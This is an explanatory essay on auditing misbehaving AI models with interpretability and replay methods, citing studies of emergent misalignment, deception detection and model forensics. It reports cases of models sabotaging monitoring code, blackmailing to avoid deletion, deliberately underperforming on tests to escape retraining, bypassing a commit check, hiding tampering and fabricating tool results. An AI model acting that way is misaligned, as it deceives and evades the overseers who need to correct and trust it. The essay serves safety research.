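# Using a known misbehaving AI model as a target for interpretability auditing

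## What investigators have once a model has been caught

Interpretability research looks inside neural networks to explain what they do. It is needed because developers don't set a language model's weights, which are billions of numbers, directly. They design a training process that sets them. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) note in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that developers almost never understand the resulting mechanisms. An interpretability audit uses interpretability techniques to check whether a model has a flaw or to find where a flaw comes from.

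When nobody disputes that a model has done something bad, investigators at least know what they are trying to explain. This might make the cause easier to find inside the model, but it doesn't tell them what the cause is. The written record of the incident may also already contain most of what they could learn by looking inside.

Aditya and Gerson, who investigate odd behaviour in openly available models, imagine a case in which staff at an AI lab catch their coding agent putting a bug in the code that monitors it. The agent, a model that writes and runs code on its own, could be scheming (covertly working against its developers), it could be confused, or it could have made an ordinary mistake. Each possibility calls for a different fix.

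### The evidence and who holds it

The lab in this story may hold four kinds of evidence:

- the transcript, which records what the agent read, the commands it ran and its chain of thought (the reasoning text a model writes before it acts or answers)
- the weights, which let investigators run the same model again and look at its internals
- earlier versions of the model, some of which may not plant bugs
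- the training data, where the habit may have started

Most other investigators have much less. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) examines an invented incident, in which a financial assistant steers clients towards a fraudulent product, from three positions. The company that built the model has "white-box" access to everything on the list. The advisory firm that deployed it has "grey-box" access to logs, prompts, tool calls and the documents the assistant consulted, but not to the weights or training data. A regulator with "black-box" access sees only the model's inputs and outputs, and needs the builder's cooperation to get anything more. Dehghantanha and Homayoun think that grey-box access is the most common kind, and that people who have it are most often the first to notice an incident. So the people who notice a problem with a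 model usually can't inspect its internals. Real access is also patchier than these categories suggest, and an investigator may have weights without training data, or logs without the system prompt.

Investigators can have more to work with when a model is open. The developers of OLMo 2, an open family of language models, published versions from intermediate stages of its later training, so Goodfire, an interpretability company, could compare the model before and after a harmful behaviour appeared. Outsiders rarely have this option with the strongest models. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) points out that worries about powerful frontier models motivate much of interpretability research, yet most of the methods need weights and activations that the owners of those models keep private.

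A developer can also give outsiders temporary access. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, sent two of its staff and a contractor from Redwood Research to work at OpenAI for six days after OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face (METR, 2026). Their remit excluded earlier incidents during training, which might be one place to start looking for the origin of the misbehaviour.

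Even the developer may lack the records needed to replay an incident. The post *If we had a misalignment warning shot* lists the message history and snapshots of the file system as the minimum. For the planted bug, that includes the code exactly as it was when the agent edited it. If the agent also interacted with live outside services, a perfect replay may be impossible. Full access doesn't guarantee an explanation either. After Claude models broke into real systems during security tests, Anthropic was able to search its own training data but found no single root cause there.

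If an earlier version of the model is available, developers can immediately go back to it. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, recounts that changes to ChatGPT in April 2025 made it more sycophantic, and that OpenAI responded by rolling them back and revising the training objective. Neither step requires finding the internal cause, so any repair that interpretability offers must compete with simpler remedies.

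### Behaviour, mechanism and objective

In a case like the planted bug, it is easy to confuse the behaviour, the mechanism and the objective. The behaviour is what the agent did, which was to put a bug in the monitoring code. The mechanism is whatever inside the model produced that edit. The objective is what the agent was trying to achieve, if anything. A confirmed incident gives investigators a label for the behaviour, but it does not establish the mechanism or the objective.

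A model's behaviour is weak evidence of its objective. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* argues that "behavior underdetermines motivation" and collects ten alarming behaviours for which researchers later found more benign explanations. In one, models working through maths problems disabled a mechanism that would have shut them down, even when told to allow the shutdown. This looked like self-preservation, but the behaviour disappeared once researchers made clear that the shutdown instruction took priority over finishing the problems. In another, Claude Opus 4.5 made up web search results after testers fed it fake defamatory material about Anthropic. The model had apparently taken the material for a prompt injection, which is text planted to hijack a model.

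The same post counts an action as misaligned if the system knowingly violated the user's intent, and as a mistake if the system caused harm without realising it. The distinction affects which fix will work. If an agent removes oversight code to make a program faster, a simple filter that holds back destructive commands until a person approves them should be enough. An agent that is trying to escape oversight would work around the filter.

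Investigators can use the chain of thought to form hypotheses about a model's objective, but it is not enough to establish what the objective is. In one of Aditya and Gerson's test settings, the model Kimi K2.5 had to polish an investment pitch and discovered that the company's main client used its product for mass surveillance. It often added a warning for the investors and gave many reasons at once for doing so. Removing the ethically troubling content cut the rate of warnings from 65% to 35%, the largest effect of any single edit, although ethics was not the reason the model cited most often. Similarly, Anthropic first reported that in its 2026 incidents Claude had apparently mistaken its real targets for part of a simulation, but later decided it had put too much weight on what Claude wrote about its own beliefs.

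A deeper worry is that a model may have no coherent objective to find. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* credits this worry mostly to the Anthropic researcher Jack Lindsey. One circuit could drive the bad edit while another represents a negative judgement of it. To get around this, the post defines a motivation as any simple factor that helps explain the model's behaviour across many contexts. That seems workable, but it makes "the objective" a summary of many experiments, which need not correspond to any single part inside the model. *Model Incrimination*, a 2026 conference paper on the same kind of investigation, accepts that nobody has ground truth about why a model acts and relies on agreement between independent experiments.

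Mechanisms are more tractable, because investigators can reach in and change them.

### The basic tools, applied to the planted bug

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes each token through a stack of layers. An activation is the list of numbers the model computes at one layer for one token. Dehghantanha and Homayoun observe that running systems rarely save these numbers. Investigators can recompute them by running the text through the model again, but only if they have both the exact weights and the exact transcript.

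One can treat an activation as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. A direction is a line in that space along which some property of the text, or of the model's state, varies. Suppose the lab averages the agent's activations when the agent edits monitoring code, averages them again when it edits other code, and subtracts the second average from the first. The difference is a candidate "monitoring code" direction. If $d$ is that direction, scaled to length one, and $a$ is a new activation, $a \cdot d$ measures how far $a$ lies along it.

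The idea that models store meaningful concepts as directions is a hypothesis, though a productive one. The Transformer Circuits Thread, where Anthropic's interpretability researchers publish, pairs it with a second hypothesis, that models represent more concepts than they have dimensions by using directions that are almost at right angles to each other.

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on activations to detect a labelled property. The lab could label the passages where its agent wrote faulty or sound code, and train a probe to tell them apart. Sharkey and colleagues warn that probes pick up correlations, which need not be causes. If all the faulty passages came from one file, the probe may have learned to recognise the file.

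Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) need no labels. An SAE is a tool, trained on a large number of activations, that rewrites each one as a sum of a few directions from a huge stock:

$$a \approx b + \sum_i f_i\, d_i$$

Here $b$ is a constant, and for any given token nearly all the strengths $f_i$ are zero. Each $d_i$ is an SAE feature, which some papers call a "latent". To interpret a feature, researchers look at the texts on which it is most active. The agent's SAE might have a feature for sarcastic advice and another for code that switches off logging. These labels are the researchers' interpretations and can be wrong.

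Steering and ablation test for causes. In steering, investigators add or subtract a multiple of a direction $d$ while the model runs, changing the activation $a$ to $a + \alpha d$, and observe how the behaviour changes. If adding the "switches off logging" direction makes a well-behaved agent plant bugs, that direction can produce the behaviour. In ablation, they remove a direction or component, or replace it with its average value, to test whether the behaviour depends on it. The two tests can give different results, because a direction that can cause sabotage may have been inactive when the agent wrote a particular bug. In *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) make a similar distinction between features that could cause an output and features that did.

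### Blind and targeted audits

In a blind audit, investigators start without knowing what, if anything, is wrong with the model. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tests this kind of audit on 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattery or a secret geopolitical loyalty, and each trained not to confess. An AI investigator questions a model, in some runs with an interpretability tool, and then submits ten guesses at the planted behaviour. One of these tools, based on sparse autoencoders (SAEs), has no known behaviour to target, so it runs 50 generic prompts through the model, collects the 50 strongest features at every token, and discards the positions where the features share no theme. If the planted behaviour surfaces only in conversations about, say, AI regulation, the generic prompts may never trigger it.

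A targeted audit starts from a confirmed behaviour and looks for its cause. The lab with the planted bug can run the model on the text that preceded the bug and check which features were active there but inactive when the agent wrote sound code. Sharkey and colleagues distinguish between starting with a network's components to work out their roles and starting with a role to find the components that fill it. A confirmed behaviour lets investigators take the second approach because it gives them a role to start from.

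The basic reason the label helps is that a model has too many features to test individually. An SAE for a large model may have two million, and a person who read one a minute without stopping would need nearly four years to get through them. Machines can read them faster, but reading a feature does not establish what it causes. Dupre la Tour and Mossing point out that measuring each feature's effect by ablation takes a separate run of the model, which would require too much compute for two million features. When the behaviour is known, investigators can rank the features by their apparent connection to it and test only the top of the list.

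Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) give an example of this ranking in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They studied versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o with emergent misalignment, meaning that after training on narrowly bad material, such as wrong advice about car maintenance, the models gave malicious answers to unrelated questions. Out of 2.1 million features, the researchers kept 1,000 whose activity had risen on prompts that bring out the malice. They steered with each of these and found ten that strongly controlled the malicious behavior. The most powerful was one that is active on toxic speech by morally questionable characters.

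This is a real success, but on a favourable case, which Wang and colleagues call "a relatively straightforward auditing scenario". They already knew the behaviour and could reproduce it easily. They also had prompts that elicited it and a model that could grade the answers, and they were comparing versions only a brief round of training apart. The lab with the planted bug might have only one transcript and would first have to re-run its agent to get more examples.

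It is also unclear how much the label helped. When Wang and colleagues repeated the ranking without the prompts that elicit malice, using only the text of the bad training sets, the toxic feature and three sarcasm features still ranked in the top 100, so the label was not needed for the shortlist in that case. It did matter for the steering step, because researchers must specify a behaviour before they can measure whether steering reduces it. Wang and colleagues did not know how well that step would work without the label.

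A high rank isn't proof of anything either. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) describes a manual check of the 200 features at each end of a similar ranking. Most had no evident link to alignment and tracked things like conversation structure or particular tokens. The researchers picked about 30 per model to test by steering. The ranking cut an enormous list to one that people could read, but identifying the relevant features still required human judgement and experiments.

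In a targeted audit, unlike most blind ones, investigators also have a transcript of the misbehaviour, which may explain it as well as interpretability tools can. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, gave AI agents a transcript of some unexpected behaviour and asked whether a particular edit to the prompt would change it. Agents that could also read the model's activations did no better than those with only the transcript. Most of the behaviours were fairly simple, such as coding mistakes, so the result may not carry over to sabotage. Still, it means that a plausible story about a feature isn't enough to show that interpretability added anything to the transcript.

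If a lab has located what causes its agent to plant bugs, it should be able to predict which other projects the agent will plant them in. Strengthening or suppressing that cause should change how often the bugs appear. Finding it should also lead to a repair that leaves the agent's other abilities intact and, by the standard Orgad and colleagues propose, works better than prompting or ordinary retraining.

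## Turning one incident into labelled examples

The lab with the planted bug has a single transcript, but most methods for finding a cause need many examples of the behaviour, plus examples of the same agent behaving well. The lab can make more examples by resampling, which means re-running the model from a chosen point in the transcript, with or without edits, to see how often it acts the same way. Anthropic has done this with its own 2026 incidents. A language model normally picks each token at random, weighted by probability, so runs that start from identical text can end differently. This gives the lab good and bad outcomes to compare, though it rules out an exact re-enactment. Dehghantanha and Homayoun cite forensic work that treats this randomness as a basic limit on reconstructing what an agent did.

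### Replaying the decision

The lab first has to decide where to restart the agent. Suppose the agent opened the monitoring code at turn 10 and wrote the faulty edit at turn 14. If the replays start just before the edit, the agent may have already settled on the bug, and nearly every replay will contain it. If they start at turn 1, many replays will never reach the monitoring code. The lab wants a point in between, from which some replays contain the bug and others don't. For long transcripts, *If we had a misalignment warning shot* suggests something like a binary search, in which the lab replays from the middle, checks how likely the bad action already is, and moves the starting point earlier or later.

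The same idea works on single sentences of the chain of thought. If $s_1, \dots, s_i$ are the sentences so far, the effect of sentence $i$ is the change in the rate of bugs once the agent has written it:

$$\text{effect}_i = p(\text{bug} \mid s_1, \dots, s_i) - p(\text{bug} \mid s_1, \dots, s_{i-1})$$

Aditya and Gerson estimate a quantity like this with 50 replays from just before each sentence and 50 from just after it. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) ran 100 replays per sentence on cases where four reasoning models had blackmailed someone in a fictional company. Because a model often returns to an idea a few sentences after it is removed, they kept resampling until the idea stayed away before measuring the outcome. Sentences about self-preservation, such as one declaring that the model's survival came before ethics, were the easiest to remove and made almost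 no difference to the blackmail. Sentences that laid out a plan mattered more, so the most alarming line in a transcript may be a poor guide to where the decision happened.

Next, the lab grades each continuation. For a planted bug, it may be able to run the code and see whether the monitoring still works. Many behaviours need a judgement, and researchers usually use another language model for this. *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (2026) reports a check of one such grader on ten agent runs from each of three settings, with agreement on 9, 6 and 10 runs respectively. Ten runs per setting is too few to pin down an error rate, but 6 out of 10 is a bad sign for anyone planning to train a probe on the labels.

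When the behaviour is rare, even small grading errors can make the "bad" examples unreliable. Suppose 35 of 640 replays contain the bug, and the grader catches all of them but also flags 2% of the sound ones. That adds about 12 false alarms, so about a quarter of the 47 flagged replays are actually sound. With only 47 to check, a person can read them all.

The lab then matches continuations that contain the bug with continuations from the same starting point that don't. Each match is a contrast pair, and Dupre la Tour and Mossing use pairs like this in their attribution method. Everything before the two continuations is identical, so a probe can't separate the two groups by detecting which file the agent had open at the start.

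A pair can't show what in the shared text made the bug possible, though. The words and the weights are the same in both cases, so the model computes the same activations on that text. The pair can only show what changes once the agent's actions diverge.

The lab needs matched controls, which are replays that change one thing about the situation and keep the rest the same. In Aditya and Gerson's investment-pitch setting, Kimi K2.5 added a warning for investors in 65% of runs. When they replaced the surveillance material with mundane content, the rate fell to 0%, so the warnings were a response to that material.

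A control can also test whether a label is correct. Aditya and Gerson gave DeepSeek R1 a maths test along with a note, supposedly from an earlier instance of R1. The note said that this instance had made the questions too easy, so that nobody could accurately assess the models for use in autonomous weapons. They then asked R1 whether it had noticed anything suspicious, and counted "no" as deception. But R1 might have thought that the question didn't cover the note. So they wrote a version in which the earlier instance had tampered with the test for fun, which gave R1 little reason to keep quiet. R1 answered "no" in only 1 of 86 runs of this version, so misunderstanding the question probably doesn't explain its "no" answers in the original.

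### Why the model should write its own examples

Writing the examples by hand would be much quicker, but they might contain reasoning that the model would never have produced. For instance, a researcher could add a line of reasoning about evading oversight to the transcript and label the result a bad example.

Macar and colleagues tested how much this matters by inserting sentences that expressed doubt, ethical concern and similar ideas into the reasoning of models that were heading towards blackmail or whistleblowing. They wrote some sentences by hand and took others from different models or from other runs of the same model. For the rest, they resampled the model at the insertion point until it produced a sentence with the right meaning. The handwritten and borrowed sentences usually had little effect on the final outcome. The resampled ones had much larger effects, and some kinds eliminated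 the blackmail or whistleblowing entirely.

The difference was smaller in the text right after the insertion. In the blackmail cases, the model ignored about 25% of handwritten sentences and 11% of resampled ones, and it changed its plan after nearly the same share of each (65% and 67%). Macar and colleagues think that foreign sentences often seem out of place, and that the model ignores them or soon overwrites them.

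They measured behaviour, not activations, so this is only indirect evidence about training data for probes. But the same concern applies to probes. If a person wrote all the bad examples and the model wrote all the good ones, a probe could score perfectly by detecting unfamiliar prose.

### How many replays, and what they are worth

To collect $k$ examples of an outcome that occurs with probability $p$, the lab needs $k/p$ replays on average. If the agent plants the bug in 5.5% of replays and the lab wants 35 examples, it needs about $35/0.055 \approx 636$ replays. The same formula applies if the agent nearly always plants the bug and the lab needs examples of good behaviour.

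The lab should budget for more than 640 replays, which by chance could easily produce 29 examples or 41. To be 95% sure of getting 35, it would need about 820. It also won't know the bug rate beforehand. If a trial batch of 100 replays contains five or six bugs, the true rate could be anywhere from roughly 2% to 12%, and the lab could need between about 300 and 1,750 replays in total. It can save a lot of compute by stopping each replay as soon as the agent has made the edit.

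Small batches are fine for common behaviours. In Karvonen and colleagues' running example, a model misstates the range of a random-number function about 87% of the time, and according to Anthropic's summary of their work, they measured each prompt edit over 30 responses. If a behaviour occurs only 5.5% of the time, a batch of 30 responses has about an 18% chance of containing no cases, even if the edit had no effect. Karvonen and colleagues end their investigations with a report that gives the baseline rate, each supported cause with the edit that demonstrates it, and the failed hypotheses with the edits that didn't change the rate. That seems like a good format for an incident too, because it shows how much evidence supports each claim.

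Plain resampling is impractical for very rare behaviours. If a behaviour appears once in a million replays, collecting 35 examples would take about 35 million replays. Goodfire's *Model diff amplification* offers a faster method when an earlier version of the model exists. At each token, the method compares the scores the two versions give to every possible next token, exaggerates the difference, and samples from the result, so changes that training introduced show up far more often. Neither version would normally write the resulting text, so investigators can use it to work out what to look for, but can't safely treat it as a sample of the model's own behaviour.

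Even 640 genuine replays all share one task, one code base and one stretch of earlier reasoning, so they don't count as 640 independent pieces of evidence about the model. They give a precise estimate of what the agent does from that point, but little information about what it does elsewhere. A commenter on *Why did my model do that*, the first version of Aditya and Gerson's post, points out that in one of their settings the opening paragraphs of the model's reasoning largely determined whether it cheated. It cheated about 80% of the time after some openings and almost never after others. Anyone who replayed from later in a single run would have found only one of these rates.

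Statisticians have a standard correction for samples that come in clusters. If $n$ replays come in groups of $m$ per starting point, and $\rho$ is the correlation between replays in the same group, they are worth about as much as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. Take $\rho = 0.1$ purely as an illustration. Then 640 replays from one starting point are worth about 10 independent examples, while 64 replays from each of ten starting points are worth about 88. So the lab should look for other incidents, or build similar tasks, before it spends more compute on the original one. When it tests a probe, it should use starting points that were absent from the training data, because fresh replays of a familiar moment make the test too easy.

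### When the incident cannot be restored

All this assumes that the lab can recreate the agent's original environment. If staff have already repaired the monitoring code, or a website that the agent consulted has changed, the rate of bugs might fall for reasons unrelated to the model, and the lab could mistake this for an effect of its edits. Reconnecting the agent to a live service might also repeat the original harm.

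*If we had a misalignment warning shot* suggests that a language model could simulate the missing tool results. The replay could then continue, but the simulated results may be wrong or look artificial, and an agent that recognises a test may behave differently. Aditya and Gerson found that Kimi K2.5 sometimes remarked that the investment-pitch task might be a simulation, but behaved much the same in those runs as in the others, which they found reassuring. A commenter replied that the model might always recognise the test and only sometimes mention it. Aditya and Gerson's data can't rule this out.

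When the bad behaviour is a single action, a simpler option is to feed the agent the recorded tool results up to the decision point, let it reason, and stop at its next command, so that no outside service needs to respond. This would work for the planted bug, but not for something like a break-in that unfolds over hundreds of commands, each of which depends on the reply to the one before. Whichever method the lab uses, it should check that unedited replays reproduce the behaviour before it draws conclusions from the edited ones.

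### Misalignment or mistake

The lab can now label which continuations contain a bug, but it still can't label any of them as sabotage. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* illustrates the problem with two transcripts in which an agent has to pay back a friend and the money goes to an email address that differs from the friend's by one letter. In one transcript, the agent had a hidden instruction to send money to the wrong address. In the other, it did the job honestly and the researchers changed the address afterwards. A grader that checks only where the money went would give both transcripts the same label.

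Researchers call the attempt to tell such cases apart model forensics. They first called it model incrimination, although they aim to clear models as much as to incriminate them. They care most about whether a model was knowingly misaligned or made an honest mistake. *How to design environments for understanding model motives* warns that people will tend to under-react while the motive is ambiguous.

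*Model Incrimination* presents six simulated settings in which agents do something concerning, and a two-step protocol for investigating why. Investigators first read the chain of thought to form hypotheses about why the model acted. They then test these by editing the prompt or environment and replaying the scenario, adding other methods where they help. *Position* (2026) calls for stronger evidence in research that attributes human-like motives to models, and its checklist fits well with this protocol. Under the checklist, researchers write down two to five innocent explanations, such as role-play or confusion, run several independent generations per prompt, and include a control that should not produce the effect.

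In one example of the protocol, Kimi K2 Thinking had a simple coding task. It had to add a type checker (a tool that looks for a certain class of programming error) to a software library, set it to run before every commit, and then commit a small marker file. The library was already full of type errors, so the new check blocked the commit. Kimi could either fix all the errors or go against its instructions and get around the check. It got around the check in 13% of runs. Its chain of thought often contained complaints about the amount of work, and sometimes claims that its own approach was more proper than the user's.

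The investigators first asked whether Kimi took the shortcut deliberately. If Kimi was avoiding effort, it should take the shortcut less often when there were fewer errors to fix, and the rate did fall smoothly as they removed errors. If Kimi had instead believed that it shouldn't fix the errors, it should sometimes have advised against fixing them when asked about the situation as an outsider, but it never did.

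They then tested whether Kimi knew that the developer would disapprove of the shortcut. A model that knew this might try to hide what it had done, so they let Kimi choose how broad a review of its work should be. A narrow review would miss the shortcut. If Kimi was trying to hide the shortcut, they expected it to choose the narrow review more often after taking the shortcut than after doing the job properly, but they saw no sign of this.

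They concluded that the laziness was real and that they had no substantial evidence of misalignment. They are right to be cautious about the second conclusion, because Kimi may have suspected a test, found the review question confusing, or been willing to cut corners but not to cover it up. The case also doesn't fit neatly into the two categories. Kimi broke an instruction on purpose, which is hardly a mistake, and it argued that its approach was better than the user's, which suggests it had some idea that the user wanted something else. In a data set, the evidence supports the label "avoids effort" but not "deceives the developer". At a 13% rate, collecting 35 examples would take only about 270 replays.

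### Innocent explanations and their limits

The ten cases with benign explanations that *If we had a misalignment warning shot* collects show how often an alarming first reading fails. Besides the two already described, they include:

- Claude Opus 4.1 blackmailed people who threatened to delete it in 86% of runs. The prompt contained a line telling it to consider what its situation implied for its ability to keep pursuing its goals. Without that line, the rate was 18%.
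- Gemini 3 Pro broke an explicit instruction to use only one particular tool after that tool stopped working properly. It no longer did so once the instructions covered what to do if the tool failed.
- Kimi K2 Thinking had to write a prompt that would make another model better at maths, and it often copied in the answers to the practice problems. It stopped when it had to write down after each turn whether it was at risk of doing this.
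- DeepSeek R1 deliberately did badly on a maths test after reading that a high score would prevent its deployment. It had often taken this passage as an instruction to underperform.

Some of these explanations are more convincing than others. An 18% blackmail rate still needs explaining. The post interprets Kimi's copying as poor judgement, but a model that knew it was cheating might also stop if it had to report on itself every turn.

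The R1 case led to a dispute that is a warning about the whole approach. In the first version of their post, Aditya and Gerson also tested OpenAI's o3 and concluded that confusion fully explained why both models underperformed. Two edits that clarified what the user wanted, without telling the model to do its best, had eliminated the underperformance in o3. One was a fake change log saying that the developers had meant to remove the passage about deployment from the documents the model could see.

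In the comments on *Why did my model do that*, a researcher who had worked on an earlier study of o3 argued that some combination of edits can almost always make a bad behaviour disappear, so its disappearance doesn't show that the model was confused. He also provided further data, with 200 runs per condition. Under many versions of the prompt, including ones that didn't mention deployment, o3 underperformed when a high score would lead to retraining or prevent its deployment, but not when the consequence was unrelated. Aditya and Gerson agreed that this answered their specific objection. They said they regretted wording the conclusion so strongly, but stood by their claim about R1.

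I think the objection is right about o3, and it applies to any edited replay. An edit that removes a behaviour shows that the behaviour depended on something the edit changed. The edit may have changed more than the investigator intended, or removed a condition that a misaligned model also needs.

Editing one factor at a time can also make a factor that matters look irrelevant. When Aditya and Gerson moved the company in the investment pitch from Myanmar to Sweden, Kimi K2.5's rate of warnings fell only from 65% to 59%. After they had removed several of its other reasons for warning investors, the same change cut the rate from 19% to 3%.

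Despite these problems, both *Model Incrimination* and Aditya and Gerson find that reading the chain of thought and editing the environment are their most useful methods. Aditya and Gerson used no methods that required access to the model's internals. One of their best results came from changing who had tampered with R1's maths test. R1 hid the tampering in 46.9% of runs when the culprit was an earlier instance of itself, and in 7.4% when it was a whistleblowing developer. Its reasoning suggested that it was trying to be consistent with its earlier self. When they repeatedly resampled to keep sentences about that shared identity out of the reasoning, the rate fell from 46.9% to 33.0%, so this line of thought was only part of the cause.

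*If we had a misalignment warning shot* adds that most interpretability work has focused on smaller units, such as a single forward pass (the computation that produces one token) or a single piece of reasoning, while real incidents involve long runs with many actions. Replays help because they can narrow a long run to one decision. Interpretability might also become more important if models stop writing readable reasoning, since investigators would need another source of hypotheses.

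### Labels for deception

Deception is the label a lab would most like to have, but it is unusually hard to get. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) defines strategic deception as systematically trying to cause a false belief in someone in order to achieve some outcome. It argues that researchers don't yet have the examples needed to tell whether a detector for it works.

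Deceptive behaviour is hard to label when it could be a reflex. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice will mislead Alice, but it has probably just learned a response to a name. To label the behaviour strategic, researchers would have to show that it depends on what the model predicts Alice will believe.

Role-play also makes examples hard to label. MASK, a test of honesty, includes a scenario in which the model plays a Secret Service agent guarding classified documents under the White House, and the President asks about a possible breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro lied to the President, but it also described its own stiff posture and steady voice, as a novelist would, so it probably wasn't trying to fool anyone.

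A prompt can also change what a model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, it kept saying so under most questioning. They think Gemini may have believed it was Qwen, in which case labelling its answers as lies would be a mistake.

None of the obvious workarounds fully solves this. Labels based on the chain of thought are reasonable for current models, which struggle to carry out complicated deception without writing it down. But any deception a model doesn't write down would be labelled honest, and a probe trained on these labels might only detect talk about deceiving people. Deliberately training a model to lie may produce another reflex, and researchers would still have to establish what the trained model believes.

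Smith and colleagues are more hopeful about agents in realistic settings, because an agent's actions can contradict what it says. An agent that says the monitoring code is sound just after disabling it gives much better evidence of deception than a chatbot that makes two inconsistent statements. But they expect real cases to have more possible explanations than laboratory ones, and they think many will be reflexes. If the lab trains a probe on its replays, it should therefore call the probe a detector of faulty monitoring code. Calling it a deception probe would assume that the model was being deceptive, which the lab is still trying to find out.

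## Locating a cause by comparing two versions of a model

A contrast pair can't show what in the shared text made the bug possible. If the lab kept an earlier version of the agent that doesn't plant bugs, it can find this out by running both versions on the same transcript, up to the faulty edit. Because the text is identical, any difference in the activations comes from the weights.

Researchers call this model diffing. It is easiest when the two versions represent things in much the same way, so that a given direction means the same in both. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) suggests that this is often true. It compares a base model, which has only learned to predict text, with versions that had further training, and reports that most features appear in both and few belong strongly to one. Diffing can therefore discard most of the two million features in a large SAE,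 but this helps only if the cause of the behaviour is among the features that remain.

### The toxic persona feature

Wang and colleagues could compare each misaligned model with a well-behaved one that had almost the same history, which few real incidents will allow. For each of eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, they had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions, along with correct, subtly wrong and obviously wrong answers. They made similar sets of secure and insecure code, then fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o on each set, which means giving the existing model a short extra round of training. They asked every copy 44 open-ended questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, and had another model grade the answers for malice. The copies trained on wrong answers became broadly malicious, while those trained on correct answers did not.

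They ran the models on the 44 questions before and after fine-tuning and computed a score for each SAE feature $i$:

$$\Delta_i = \bar f_i^{\,\text{after}} - \bar f_i^{\,\text{before}}$$

Here $\bar f_i$ is the feature's average strength over all tokens. Each feature's number is its rank by average score across nine misaligned models, so feature #1 rose the most.

They then steered the original GPT-4o in two rounds. In the first, they added each of the top 1,000 features at a fixed strength, 0.4 times the typical size of an activation at that layer. In the second, they tried each of the 40 features that had produced the most malice at 15 strengths and kept the highest strength that left at most 10% of answers incoherent. This gave them the final ten features. Subtracting these features from the misaligned models also reduced the malice.

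Success in both directions is good evidence that a feature influences the behaviour. It is weaker evidence that the feature's rise caused the behaviour, because subtraction can push a feature below its level before the bad training. In OpenAI's summary of the study, *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), subtracting the toxic persona feature almost eliminated malice in the model trained on insecure code but left more of it in the one trained on bad legal advice. OpenAI also describes steering as a "blunt instrument" that can make answers incoherent or end them abruptly.

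The toxic persona feature ranked tenth. In web text, it is most active on quotes from morally questionable characters, such as a wartime German pilot laughing about firing on a crowd. In chats, it is most active on jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training), especially those that tell the model to play a character without rules. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the feature's peak strength scores 0.96 at separating these persona jailbreaks from ordinary instructions and 0.93 at separating them from other jailbreaks. When Wang and colleagues steered GPT-4o towards the feature, it answered like a comically evil villain.

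They propose that GPT-4o learned this kind of character from ordinary text, long before the fine-tuning, and that training on bad advice strengthens it because such a character would give bad advice. To support this, they show that steering the original model towards the feature made it better at predicting every set of bad advice and worse at predicting almost every set of good advice, so training on the bad sets would tend to strengthen the feature.

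The rise in this one feature perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones across the synthetic data sets tested. But nine of those misaligned models had also been used to rank the features, so the result probably overstates how well the feature would separate new models.

When Wang and colleagues mixed bad examples into good data, the toxic persona feature became more active once 5% of the data was bad, while malicious answers appeared only at 25% for health advice and 75% for code. This makes the feature a promising early warning. But it was not very active in some models trained on human-written data, which gave malicious answers along with many garbled ones. Wang and colleagues think this was probably a different phenomenon, but an auditor who monitored only the toxic persona feature would have missed it.

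A smaller experiment in the same study is closer to the planted bug. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of cheating on software tests. The resulting model gave no malicious answers to the 44 questions, but it became more likely to claim results from tools it didn't have and to sabotage oversight by removing safety checks that got in the way of a task. The researchers repeated the diffing on prompts that brought out this behaviour and examined the top 100 features. Steering with a feature for descriptions of crimes increased sabotage of oversight the most, and steering with a feature for deception produced the second-largest increase in false claims about tools.

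The standard questions showed nothing wrong with this model, so the researchers needed prompts aimed at its specific misbehaviour. They call the work preliminary, but it gives the lab a reason to run its comparison on the text that led to the bug as well as on a standard set of alarming questions.

### Features that fall after bad training

The original ranking covered only features that rose. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, published in December 2025, applies the same method to the 1,000 features that fell the most. Many of the useful ones relate to answering questions or giving advice.

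The feature that fell the most is most active on explanatory web articles in a tone much like ChatGPT's. In chats, it peaks at the marker that opens the assistant's reply. OpenAI calls it the "assistant persona" feature. Adding it back brought both malicious and incoherent answers below 1% in every misaligned model. Each of the other features that reduced malicious answers made the answers less coherent.

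Many of the features that could restore good behaviour produced little malice when OpenAI subtracted them from the original model. The company therefore interprets them as protective, and the toxic and sarcastic features as active drivers. So steering can suppress a behaviour without revealing its cause. If the lab's agent stops planting bugs when staff strengthen a feature for careful code review, the agent may still have planted the bugs for some other reason. Training on a few hundred good examples also reversed the misalignment, and that requires no knowledge of the cause.

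### The same search in open models

GPT-4o's weights are private, so outsiders can't check these results directly. *Finding "misaligned persona" features in open-weight models* (2025) reports a partial replication in two much smaller models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, after fine-tuning on bad medical advice. For each model, the researchers averaged the activations just before the reply began, subtracted the original version's average from the fine-tuned version's, and looked for the SAE features whose directions were most similar to the difference. This reduced 131,072 features to 200. They then chose ten per model using automatic descriptions and steering tests on 32 multiple-choice questions. The chosen features included ones for fictional villains, psychological manipulation and jailbreaks that ask for an evil persona.

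Ablating the ten features at a single layer made misaligned answers much rarer, but didn't eliminate them, and the models stayed coherent. Some misalignment may have remained because each feature captures little of the overall difference. The highest cosine similarity between any chosen feature and that difference was 0.141, so even the closest feature's direction accounts for only about 2% of the difference's squared length.

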